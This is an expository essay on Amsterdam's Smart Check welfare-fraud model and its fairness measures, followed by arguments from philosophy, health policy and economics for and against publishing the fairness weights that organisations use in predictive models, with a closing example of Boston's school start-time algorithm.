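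The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model was trained to predict whether a case was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted staff could interpret subjectively. Lighthouse Reports points out that if caseworkers had wrongly applied the label to non-Dutch people more often, the model could have learned to do the same.

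### One measure out of four

Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the city's first model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not warrant investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
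| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because investigations without cause harm people, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it thought focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the predictions and not enough on the overall impact on vulnerable groups.

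The city's handbook contains a decision tree that can lead to the same choice. If a model's interventions can hurt people, the builder must choose whose treatment matters most. Choosing "everyone in the group" leads to the false positive share, "people who face the intervention" to the false discovery rate, and "people who do not deserve it" to the false positive rate. According to the handbook, the false positive share is also practical because it requires only the number of people wrongly flagged and the size of the group. The city did not have to find out how many of the people it left alone should have been investigated.

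The law gave little guidance on this choice. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a research report from Eindhoven University of Technology, notes that Dutch lawyers and data scientists are often still unsure how far such measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

The city's reason was respectable, but a model can meet the city's standard perfectly and still be very unequal on the other measures. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group and the flagging rates stayed the same. The false discovery rate would be 15/34.6, or 43%, for Dutch applicants and 15/53.0, or 28%, for non-Dutch applicants. The gap would grow from 6 points to 15.

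The false positive rates would also differ. The figures in the table imply that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants did not warrant investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, the rates would be 28% and 37%, so non-Dutch applicants who did not warrant investigation would still be more likely to be flagged. Adopting a single measure amounts to giving the gap it captures a weight of 1 and every other gap a weight of 0.

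### Reweighting by nationality

When the city tested the first model in May 2022, it found that the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city corrected for the two nationality disparities and did not try to correct any others.

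The city did so by reweighting the training data. Each past case has a weight that multiplies its error during training, so a case with a weight of 1.25 counts as one and a quarter cases. Among people who had warranted investigation, the city raised the weights of those with a Western nationality and lowered the weights of the rest. It did the opposite among people who had not.

A common formula for such weights takes the number of cases expected if nationality and outcome were unrelated and divides it by the actual number. Suppose that in the data, 40 of 100 people with a Western nationality warranted investigation, as did 60 of 100 people with a non-Western nationality. The expected number for each group is 50, so the 40 Western cases get a weight of 50/40, or 1.25, and the 60 non-Western cases get 50/60, or 0.83. Once the other cases are weighted the same way, half of each group counts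 as having warranted investigation, and the model is less likely to link traits that are common among non-Western applicants with risk.

The city applied these weights to past cases, not to fairness objectives. If it had published them, readers could have seen which nationalities it was trying to help but not which measure it was trying to equalise. The city used the false positive share only afterwards, to check whether the reweighting had worked. By that measure it had worked, because the shares for Western and non-Western applicants were now almost the same.

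The original model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for people without children, and the reweighting widened the difference. The city did not notice, because its bias analysis "did not look at whether a benefit applicant had children", as a spokesperson later told the reporters. Other public bodies had checked less. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French social security agency CNAF said it had never audited its model for bias.

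No organisation can check every group. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam, warned that equal results for migrants overall could hide unequal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in particular postcodes. Five yes-or-no characteristics produce 32 combinations. Smart Check's later pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, or about 50 per combination, enough to measure only the largest gaps. Builders therefore have to prioritise some groups, but they can publish a list of the groups they tested.

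### The threshold and the pilot

In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on new applicants, and this time being flagged had real consequences. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the city's entry in the public register. The biases reversed, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also increased the number of investigations, though it was barely more likely than caseworkers to find a case that deserved one.

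Smart Check flagged anyone who scored above 0.56, a threshold that Lighthouse Reports suspects was too low. Choosing a threshold implies a judgement about how bad a needless investigation is compared with a missed case. If a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that an application warranted investigation, this threshold would make sense for someone who considered a needless investigation about 1.3 times (0.56/0.44) as bad as a missed case.

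But the scores came from training data in which more than half of the cases had warranted investigation, whereas the ordinary process flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose, for illustration, that the true share was 50% in the training data and 7% among real applicants. Correcting for that difference means multiplying the threshold odds of 1.3 by 7/93, which gives about 0.1, or a roughly 9% chance that a case warrants investigation. Flagging people at that level makes sense only if missing a case is about ten times as bad as investigating someone needlessly. The city is unlikely to have chosen that ratio openly, because it had set out to reduce needless investigations.

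A higher threshold could have reduced the number of investigations, but Lighthouse Reports found it harder to explain why the biases had reversed. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, though he accepted that the city could not rule out that the model was discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in late November 2023.

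The city went back to screening by caseworkers. Its own tests had found that they, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that returning to the old process was also a decision, since that process was also biased. Nobody could say which process was more biased during the pilot, because the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening and there was nothing to compare it with.

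### What the city disclosed, to whom and when

Welfare recipients heard about the project fairly early, through the Participation Council, a committee of 15 recipients, advocates and other representatives. City employees first presented the plan to the council in the fall of 2021. They reduced the number of variables and removed age in response to its comments. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It added that the algorithm was "disproportionate", because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

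This objection was to the whole project, so no set of fairness weights would have answered it. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalled a simpler question: "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" The city could not have answered with test results for each group, because it did not run the initial model until two months after the council's letter. The city's handbook, published that same month, advises builders to choose a definition of fairness with the people affected and show them simulated results for different groups.

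The city continued without the council's support. In January 2024, it abolished the Participation Council, citing an evaluation that found the system was not working properly (City of Amsterdam, 2024).

Elected city council members learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member, felt they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

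From spring 2023, the public could read about the model in the Algorithm Register's entry *Researchworthiness*. The entry includes the city's claim of more equal treatment and describes the data, safeguards and human checks, but it does not name the fairness measure or give results for any group. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after stopping the project. The entry lists the model as out of use, but it still presents the advantages the city expected before the pilot and omits what the pilot found.

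Journalists got much more. Lighthouse Reports filed a public records request in January 2023, and the city promptly handed over code and documentation, and later several versions of the model. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that European data protection law barred the city from sharing real applicants' records. The journalists therefore wrote their own tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and returned only total counts of the four outcomes for groups defined by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood. The counts covered the training and test data, the trial before the pilot, and the pilot, with results from before and after the reweighting.

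This arrangement protected the applicants' privacy, but it required the journalists to trust the officials who ran the tests. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier work, including the original split between training and test data. Some results for the reweighted model differed from those in the bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation and found that the results largely agreed with the city's internal reports.

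### Results on the measures the city did not choose

With the four counts for each group, anyone can calculate all the measures in the table. Lighthouse Reports found that as the reweighting closed the gap in false positives between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. It found the problem for parents the same way. If the city had released only the false positive shares for the nationalities it had tried to help, the reweighting would have looked like a complete success. The city could have honestly stated that it gave full weight to the false positive share, but that would not have revealed either problem.

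Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off, however, when it says that reducing bias on one measure will "invariably" increase it on another if the groups have different base rates. The impossibility theorems rule out satisfying all the measures at once, but they don't rule out improving an imperfect model on every measure.

For example, suppose a better model correctly flagged five more of every 100 Dutch applicants than the first model did, and wrongly flagged one fewer of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, with the base rates unchanged.

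| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging rate | 18.5 points | 12.5 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 3.0 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 15.5 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 2.6 points |

All four gaps shrink. A trade-off is unavoidable only once a model is on the Pareto frontier. Smart Check's larger gap in false discovery rates therefore resulted from how the city changed this particular model and may have been avoidable. To judge whether it was, outsiders would need the same counts for the other models the city could have built.

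## The case for disclosing the weights

Amsterdam handed over its files when journalists asked for them. Whether an organisation has a duty to disclose its priorities even when nobody asks is a moral question. Sonboli, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* that calling a system fair is not enough when it recommends products or loans, because its users need to know its specific fairness objectives. Five arguments from philosophy, health policy and economics lead towards that conclusion, but they differ on what an organisation should disclose and to whom.

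### Weights as value judgements

The oldest argument concerns science in general. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, reasoned roughly like this:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.
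4. Therefore scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner argued that a tester should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound, because a mistake about the drug could kill someone.

Douglas developed this reasoning in 2000 as the argument from "inductive risk", and Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024) extends it to machine learning. An engineer can tolerate more errors from an image recogniser that switches on office lights than from one that keeps a self-driving car from hitting people. Johnson also doubts that engineers can stay neutral by caring only about scientific virtues such as simplicity. American regulators approved the sleeping drug Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women, because the trials had ignored average differences in metabolism.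 This simplification suited men, but twenty years later researchers found that women were getting nearly twice as much as they should.

A fairness weight is a clearer case than any of these. In the hiring example, tests can measure each model's gaps, but they can't determine how much of one gap the employer should accept to reduce the other. If technical expertise gives people authority only over questions that evidence can settle, engineers have no special authority over the weights.

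Some of Rudner's critics replied that scientists can avoid value judgements by reporting probabilities and leaving the decisions to others. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with the critics about the original argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Model builders can similarly leave the decision to a client by mapping the Pareto frontier with the kind of unbiased search that Champion describes and letting the client choose from it. The client then makes most of the judgement and has a priority to disclose, but the builders still decide which objectives to plot.

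Sterkenburg makes the best recent objection to Johnson in *Values in Machine Learning*. Sterkenburg argues that although data alone never determine which learning method to use, the choice need not rest entirely on social values, because engineers often have good theoretical reasons for preferring one method to another. Sterkenburg still accepts that engineers inevitably make value judgements when they put those reasons into practice. The objection has little force against fairness weights, because no theory of learning provides a reason to prefer a particular ratio between demographic parity and equal opportunity.

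The bigger weakness is the step from "engineers have no special authority" to "the organisation should disclose". A company's directors could agree that the weights are value judgements and claim the right to make them as the owners' representatives. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make and might have made. For models, this supports giving whoever has the authority to decide a written record of the weights, the alternatives and the reasons. In a public body, elected representatives have that authority and answer to voters, so the argument soon leads to public disclosure. Amsterdam's council members should have seen the fairness priorities well before the month in which officials planned to start the pilot. In a private firm, the argument alone supports disclosure only to the directors or the client.

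### Justifying power over people

Directors who have the right to choose the weights still use them on other people. A second argument holds that anyone with power over people must justify it on grounds those people can know. The philosopher John Rawls made this demand of a society's basic institutions, whose principles he thought should be public knowledge. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, make a similar demand of predictive models, although they draw on a different part of Rawls's work. Their argument can be put this way:

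1. An organisation that uses a model to make decisions about people should be able to justify those decisions.
2. Some predictions will be wrong, so the justification cannot be that every decision is correct.
3. It must instead rest on the model's goals, the way the builders turned those goals into numbers, the model's performance, and its consistent use.
4. The public cannot assess such a justification without information about all four.
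5. Therefore the organisation should publish that information.

Loi and colleagues' main example is a stadium whose owners want face recognition at the gates to keep out terrorists. The vendor would have to state its goals, such as security, fairness and little disruption, and explain the "mathematical balance" between them, for instance that it gives equal weight to letting in one terrorist and turning away one innocent fan. It would also have to name its fairness measure, here equal false positive and false negative rates across race and gender groups, and publish test results. Loi and colleagues expect outsiders to object to these statements, and consider that a benefit. Security experts, for example, might say that missing a terrorist is far worse than stopping a fan.

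Suppose a vendor discloses that its system counts a missed terrorist and a wrongly stopped fan as equal errors, and there is one terrorist in a crowd of 50,000. A system that stops nobody makes one error, while a system that catches the terrorist but wrongly stops two fans makes two. By the vendor's standard, the system that stops nobody is better. Readers could work this out from the disclosed weights, but not from a promise to "balance security and convenience."

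Loi and colleagues also want proof that the organisation applies the same model to everyone. They imagine a hospital that allocates scarce life-saving treatment by lottery until the head physician's son needs it and the person in charge simply gives it to him. For similar reasons, an organisation that retrains a model used for important decisions should announce and justify the change. If the design is justified and the organisation applies it consistently, they argue, the resulting decisions are just even when the model misjudges someone. This part of the argument comes from Rawls, who thought the outcomes of just institutions are themselves just.

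Disclosing the weights differs from the explanations lenders might give individuals. A rejected borrower may learn that a higher income would have changed the result, but that explanation rests on the assumption that the lender should judge people by income. Such explanations can also mislead. If a lender sets separate thresholds to equalise error rates between racial groups, some applicants will learn that they would have got the loan if they were of another race. Unless they were also told about the fairness objective, they would naturally take this for ordinary discrimination.

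The argument supports disclosing objectives, weights, reasons and results together. It also applies to private firms, since Loi and colleagues accept profit as a legitimate goal that a firm can state and defend. The disclosure is for the public, or a regulator acting for it, so that people can judge the system impartially, whether or not it has made a decision about them.

A decision can arguably be justified without being publicly justified. A hospital's triage rule can be sound even if the hospital keeps it secret. Loi and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that decisions lack even a provisional justification if the organisation has not declared how it turned its values into numbers. But they could reasonably reply that the hospital has still not justified its rule to anyone. Several incompatible definitions of fairness are defensible, so a person who loses under one of them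 cannot tell a reasoned choice from a careless or self-serving one.

This reply is more convincing when the decision is hard to avoid. Customers can avoid a shop whose priorities they dislike, but welfare applicants have no other office to go to, and job seekers may have little choice if most employers in their field buy the same screening tool. The case for disclosure by private firms therefore depends on how much power they have.

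Another doubt is whether the published numbers reflect what happens to people. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes". The stadium's error rates, for example, do not show whether guards politely check a person's ticket or throw them out. If the aim is to justify power over people, the organisation also has to report what happened to them.

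### Contesting a priority

People who lose out may want to change a decision as well as assess it. Muralidharan and Savulescu list the ability to challenge decisions among the benefits that people often claim for transparency. As applied to weights, the argument goes:

1. People should be able to challenge decisions that harm them.
2. They cannot do so effectively without knowing what the decisions rest on.
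3. Some decisions rest on how an organisation ranked its fairness objectives.
4. Therefore the people those decisions harm should know the ranking.

The fairness objective is the only reason the lender with separate thresholds refuses a group A applicant with an 85% chance of repaying, so that applicant has an interest in knowing about it. A group A applicant with a 60% chance would be refused with or without the objective, and would do better to check whether the lender has recorded their income correctly.

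Knowing the weight itself would not help either applicant much. The first applicant needs to know that a fairness objective changed the result, what it was for and what the threshold would otherwise have been. The weight is similarly unhelpful when an organisation chooses among finished models. In the hiring example, any raw weight above 0.35 selects model B, so persuading the employer to lower it from 0.6 to 0.5 would not have changed the choice of model. To contest the priority usefully, the applicant would need to know which other models the employer could have chosen and whether any of them would have changed the decision.

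These disputes suggest that people can contest a priority they cannot see. ProPublica used scores and arrest records to challenge COMPAS without a statement of weights, and Lighthouse Reports found Smart Check's problems from counts of outcomes. Outcomes may even be better evidence than the weights, because they can reveal harms the builders never considered, such as the higher false positive rate for parents.

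However, those challenges required journalists with data, time and statistical skill, which a single defendant rarely has. If Northpointe had stated its fairness priority and its reasons beforehand, critics of COMPAS could have started by asking whether that priority was right. Harrison, Hanson and Ur, in *Towards Supporting and Documenting Algorithmic Fairness in the Data Science Workflow*, point out that even Northpointe's defence did not describe any alternative models. The public still did not know what else the company had considered or why it chose its definition. The researchers want builders to document why they chose one imperfect model over the others, and they complain that existing tools mostly explain or test a single model.

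Outcomes are enough to show that something is wrong, but knowing the objectives, reasons and alternatives helps people argue about what to do instead. Disclosure is mainly for the people the model judges and the lawyers and advocates who act for them. The argument applies to private firms whenever they make decisions that people should be able to challenge. Harrison and colleagues present their proposal as consumer protection.

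Disclosure is not enough if nobody has to respond to objections. Amsterdam's Participation Council saw the city's plans and objected in writing to the whole experiment, but the city went ahead.

### Public reasons and a route of appeal

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin tackled this problem in health care. No country can afford every treatment that would help someone, so health systems and insurers must refuse some reasonable requests. People disagree about which to refuse, and no moral principle is detailed enough to settle the disagreement. Daniels and Sabin therefore asked what procedure would give a patient reason to accept a refusal as legitimate. They called their answer "accountability for reasonableness".

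Wong, in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, applies it to predictive models. Different fairness measures serve different people. A judge may care most about how many of the defendants whom a tool rates high risk go on to reoffend, while a defendant from a minority group may care most about the chance of a wrong high-risk rating. A builder cannot satisfy all of these measures, just as a health system cannot fund every treatment. Wong's argument is then:

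1. No model can satisfy every reasonable claim about fairness at once.
2. People reasonably disagree about which claims should come first, and no agreed principle settles the disagreement.
3. In such cases, a priority is legitimate only if it comes from a fair procedure.
4. A fair procedure requires public priorities, public reasons and a route of appeal.
5. Therefore organisations should publish their fairness priorities and the reasons for them.

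The full procedure has four conditions. The publicity condition requires decisions about priorities and their rationales to be open to the public. The relevance condition requires reasons that "fair-minded" people would accept as relevant, meaning people who seek terms of cooperation they can justify to one another. The revision and appeals condition requires ways to challenge a priority and to change it when new evidence or arguments appear. The regulative condition requires public regulation to ensure that organisations meet the other three.

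Wong adds that an organisation's choice of fairness measure is legitimate only if the organisation explains in plain language what its model does and which groups gain or lose. Publishing only a list of weights would not meet this requirement.

This argument comes closest of the five to requiring disclosure of the weights themselves, because the publicity condition covers priorities as well as reasons. But priorities can be stated without numbers. An employer that picked model C, which no weight selects, could still meet the condition by explaining its choice.

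The argument also extends to private firms. Daniels and Sabin had private health plans in mind as well as public agencies, and they recognised that legitimacy is harder for a company to achieve because it answers directly to shareholders and only indirectly to everyone else. Wong relies on regulation to overcome this difficulty. The disclosure is meant for the general public, especially the people the model affects.

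The relevance condition has attracted the most criticism. Daniels and Sabin compare fair-minded people to footballers who accept rules because the rules make for a better game. Critics reply that the comparison does not show which reasons to exclude. A company could justify its weights by saying that they maximise profit, and its shareholders and rejected applicants might disagree about whether that reason is relevant. If nobody can say which reasons qualify, an organisation could publish almost any reason and claim to have met the condition.

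Wong turns to Badano's proposed replacement, which requires decision-makers to look for reasons that every reasonable person can accept. Since any priority creates losers, they should choose the option most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable. Overall efficiency could not override the claims of the most vulnerable. This gives the condition more content but also favours one way of combining objectives. If the size of each normalised gap in the hiring example measures the strength of the complaint against it, Badano's rule amounts to minimising the largest gap, which picks model C. Someone who prefers to minimise total complaints could reasonably reject the rule, and the disagreement about fairness would continue as a disagreement about procedure.

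Disclosure is still useful in that situation because people can see which rule the organisation followed and challenge it. Even if the published reason is bad, they have something to appeal against.

Another problem is that Wong assumes that using a model is acceptable in the first place, which the Participation Council rejected. Curto and Comim (2023), in *Fairness*, avoid this assumption with a process that first lets stakeholders decide against building the system. If the project continues, the development team has to justify how it ranks users' preferences and explain to users the imperfect trade-offs that remain. But the organisation that builds or sells the model also identifies the stakeholders, so it can influence the agreement by choosing who takes part. It should therefore list the people it consulted and those it left out alongside the published reasons.

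### Detecting discrimination

The last argument, an economic one, is that human decision-makers can hide discrimination, even from themselves, whereas a regulator can inspect and test an algorithm. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein developed this idea, and Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) turned it into a mathematical model in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*.

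They begin with a well-meaning planner who makes the decisions herself. She has a limited number of places, such as jobs, and predicts how well each applicant would do. She also has an equity preference, a weight ψ (psi) that says how much she values good results for each group. She wants to maximise

Σ ψ_g × (predicted result) over everyone admitted from each group g

and so she ranks applicants by ψ_g times their predicted result and admits them in order until the places run out. Suppose the weight is 1 for the advantaged group and 1.25 for the disadvantaged group, and the last place goes to someone with a weighted score of 0.5. The threshold is then a predicted result of 0.5 for the advantaged group and 0.5/1.25, or 0.4, for the disadvantaged group.

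The weights change only the thresholds. Whatever her views on equity, the planner wants the most accurate predictions she can get, so she uses all the data, including group membership, and adds no fairness terms to the training. Rahman and colleagues instead put their weights into the training loss. The planner doesn't need to do this because she can set a different threshold for each group, though the law may not allow that in practice.

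In the second half of the model, private firms make the decisions, and some of them discriminate by giving less weight to good results from the disadvantaged group. The regulator does not know which firms discriminate or which characteristics predict performance. It can only decide which characteristics firms may use and whether they may use group membership.

Suppose a discriminating employer values the output of disadvantaged workers at half its true worth. Strong applicants have a predicted output of 0.8, and 30% of them are disadvantaged. Weak applicants have a predicted output of 0.5, and 60% of them are disadvantaged. If the employer cannot see group membership, it values the average strong applicant at 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.68 and the average weak applicant at 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.35. It therefore ranks strong applicants first, as a fair employer would.

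Now the employer can use postcodes, which don't predict output but reveal a lot about group membership. In one area 90% of the applicants at each level are disadvantaged, and in another only 10% are. A strong applicant from the first area is worth 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or 0.44, to the employer. A weak applicant from the second is worth 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5), or about 0.48, and gets the job. A regulator would ban postcodes if it knew they didn't help predict output, but otherwise it would have to weigh the risk of discrimination against the risk of banning something useful.

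Rambachan and colleagues measure discrimination as the share of discriminating firms whose decision rules differ from those of fair firms in the same position. The result depends on what firms disclose:

| How firms decide | What they disclose | Does the regulator know which characteristics predict performance? | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Nothing | No | Above zero |
| Algorithm | The decision rule | No | Above zero |
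| Algorithm | The data, training procedure and decision rule | Yes | Zero |

The decision rule alone does not help the regulator, who would see that the employer uses postcodes but not whether postcodes predict output. With the data and the training procedure as well, the regulator can ban group membership, allow every other characteristic that predicts output, and ban the rest, so a discriminating employer has no way to act on its preference.

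This is the strongest result in favour of disclosure, but it supports giving a regulator the underlying files, not requiring anyone to disclose a weight. The hidden weight in the model is the low value the employer places on disadvantaged workers. Asking for it would be pointless, because a discriminating employer would claim to value everyone equally. The argument applies mainly to private firms, and it offers little to rejected applicants or the public, who could not analyse the files themselves.

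Reaching zero also requires strong assumptions. People with the same predictive characteristics must perform equally well on average in both groups, and weaker characteristics must be more common in the disadvantaged group. Firms must comply in good faith, and there must be enough data to reveal the truth. Everyone must also agree on what the algorithm should predict. Rambachan and colleagues cite the health model that predicted cost instead of illness as a case where that agreement was missing, so the files have to come with the reasons for choosing the target.

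*Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) questions whether a regulator needs so much disclosure. It shows that simple explanations of a complex model can be a good second-best tool if they focus on where the firm's interests diverge from the regulator's. For example, a regulator worried about low job offer rates for minority applicants could demand an explanation of what drives those rates. This would be cheaper than a full audit, but the regulator would first have to know where the interests diverge. Postcodes caused trouble in the hiring example because the regulator could not tell whether the employer had an honest reason to use them.

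A declared weight is more useful if the regulator allows firms to favour a disadvantaged group, a possibility Rambachan and colleagues leave out of their regulatory model. Different thresholds could then reflect either an openly chosen policy or something the firm would rather not admit. In the planner's example, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.4 imply a weight of 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, for the disadvantaged group. If a firm declared that weight but used thresholds of 0.5 and 0.45, the implied weight would be only 1.11, and the regulator could ask the firm to explain the difference.

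## The case for leaving weights vague or confidential

An organisation could accept all five of those arguments and still hesitate to publish its weights. Publishing them might offend people, break up a working compromise or help cheats. It might also make a number seem authoritative when it is false or means very little.

### Trade-offs people refuse to make openly

In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt examined how societies ration things people need to stay alive, such as kidney dialysis when there are too few machines. A society that calls life priceless but buys too few machines breaks its own principle. Every way of choosing who gets treatment, whether by market, lottery, committee or custom, offends some value the society holds. Calabresi and Bobbitt thought societies cope by obscuring the choice, or by changing the method when its drawbacks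 become too visible. On this view, a hospital does harm by announcing how it weighs an old patient's life against a young one's, even if its doctors have always weighed them that way.

Fiske and Tetlock (1997) offer a psychological explanation in *Taboo Trade-offs*. They argue that people organise their relationships using four models: sharing within a community, rank, equal turns and market prices. A taboo trade-off explicitly values something from one model in the terms of another, as when someone offers cash for a kidney. People feel that anyone who even considers the offer has failed as a friend, parent or citizen.

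Publicity can also make decisions worse. Fiske and Tetlock describe an experiment in which participants played drug regulators deciding whether to approve an anti-clotting drug. The drug would save 300, 600 or 900 people, and its side effects would kill nobody, 100 people or 300. The researchers told participants that a safer drug would almost certainly not appear within a year. Yet when participants expected to answer publicly for approving a drug that would kill some people and save more, many tried to postpone the decision for a year or refer it to another agency. A model builder who must publish a weight might similarly leave it at the software's default and blame the software.

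This objection applies to some weights more than others. Demographic parity resembles equal turns, and equal opportunity is closer to reward in proportion to merit. Fiske and Tetlock treat that conflict as a familiar quandary in American politics. They expect much less outrage when the two models are close, as these are, than when someone puts a price on what a community shares. Disclosing a weight that trades fairness against money is therefore riskier. Amsterdam would probably have caused more anger by announcing how many euros in savings would justify one needless investigation than by announcing a ratio between two fairness gaps.

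An agency can keep publishing a price even when it provokes public anger. England's health technology agency, NICE, has for more than twenty years stated roughly how much it will normally pay for an extra year of healthy life. In 2008, the press fiercely attacked its proposal to refuse four kidney cancer drugs because of their cost. NICE then relaxed its limit for treatments that extend life for people near death, but it continued to publish a limit.

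Fiske and Tetlock do not recommend secrecy. They point out that in a democracy someone usually exposes a hidden trade-off, and that political opponents have every reason to do so. They want each member of a decision-making body to work out solutions under all four models, so that the body can then combine those solutions. A transplant commission, for example, might set a medical threshold and hold a lottery among the patients who meet it. This is good advice for making a choice, but an official could use the same care over symbolism to disguise one.

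In *Fairness Trade-offs in Expert Evaluation*, Borowiecki and Law (2026) study juries, mainly in classical music competitions, and note that transparency makes decisions easier to scrutinise but changes how evaluators express their views. A committee setting a model's weights could therefore debate them in private and publish the result with its reasons, without attributing a position to each member.

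### Agreements that rest on vagueness

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for cases where people accept the same outcome without agreeing on the reasons for it. Two legislators may support the same sentencing guidelines even if one believes in retribution and the other in rehabilitation. If they had to settle the purpose of punishment first, they might never agree on any guidelines.

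Objectives are harder to leave vague with a machine learning model, because someone has to specify what it should optimise. Coyle and Weller (2020), in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*, warned that policymakers who use such models will have to be more explicit about their objectives, which will expose trade-offs that had been obscure. Coyle developed the point in *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, published by Brookings. Officials can write the rules for an emergency business loan without deciding whether the aim is to save jobs or to lend to firms that will repay. If a program makes the decisions, someone has to set the weight on each aim, even if the weights are equal. Coyle thinks more openness about objectives might eventually be healthy for democracies, but she also writes that "compromises work by politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions".

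However, a confidential weight is still an exact number in the program, known only to the people who wrote it, so confidentiality does not restore the vagueness. Coyle's own main example shows the danger. When the pandemic stopped school exams in the United Kingdom, the government used an algorithm to adjust the grades teachers had predicted. It gave most weight to matching each school's results from previous years, so it marked down the best pupils at schools that usually did badly. It also left out small classes, which spared many pupils at private schools. The government abandoned the grades within days. Its aim had been to prevent grade inflation, and Coyle observes that if it had said so beforehand, statisticians might have warned it of the consequences.

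Sunstein's point counts against demanding a weight from everyone. In the hiring example, a manager who gives the selection-rate gap a weight of 0.4 and one who gives it 0.9 both prefer model B. They can choose B without agreeing on a weight, and making them agree on one would cause an argument that could not change their choice. The employer can still publish B's gaps alongside those of the models it rejected.

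### Boston's school start times

Boston's school district wanted high schools to start later so that teenagers could get more sleep. In 2017 it worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who extended their program for planning the district's bus routes to cover start times. According to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), the program dealt with about 10^120 options in around thirty minutes. Its goals included starting high schools later, cutting costs, reducing the disparity between white and minority students' start times, protecting special education programmes and getting young children home before dark. Officials said elementary schools had to start earlier to limit transport costs, GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017) reported.

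The plan did well on the district's own measure of equity. Under the existing schedule, white students were the only group whose most common start time was in the desirable slot, between 8 and 9 a.m., and only 39% of them had it. The plan would have given that slot to about 54% of students in every major racial and ethnic group.

But the plan would have changed start times at 84% of schools, moving some from 9:30 to 7:15. Parents complained about lost sleep, the cost of after-school care and children on three different bus schedules. More than 8,000 people signed a petition. About two weeks after the school committee voted for the plan, the superintendent withdrew it because it had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The district kept the new bus routes but gave up as much as $15 million in further savings.

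Some of the anger looks like a reaction to a taboo trade-off. Protesters carried signs reading "Families over algorithms" and "Students are not widgets". Most of their complaints were practical, though. A plan drawn up by hand with the same start times would have disrupted the same families.

The district had not tried full disclosure. It had reached about 10,000 people through 17 meetings and other outreach, but The Regulatory Review found that it had not effectively explained how individual schedules would change. Joi Ito, who then directed the MIT Media Lab, had signed a newspaper article criticising the political process behind the plan, but changed his mind after meeting the researchers. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he writes that parents did not know all the goals, and that the gains sounded vague beside the specific losses. The researchers showed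 him a photograph of protesters, nearly all of them white, while white families made up about 15% of the school population. He believes people who had understood the goals would have agreed that the new schedule was better overall.

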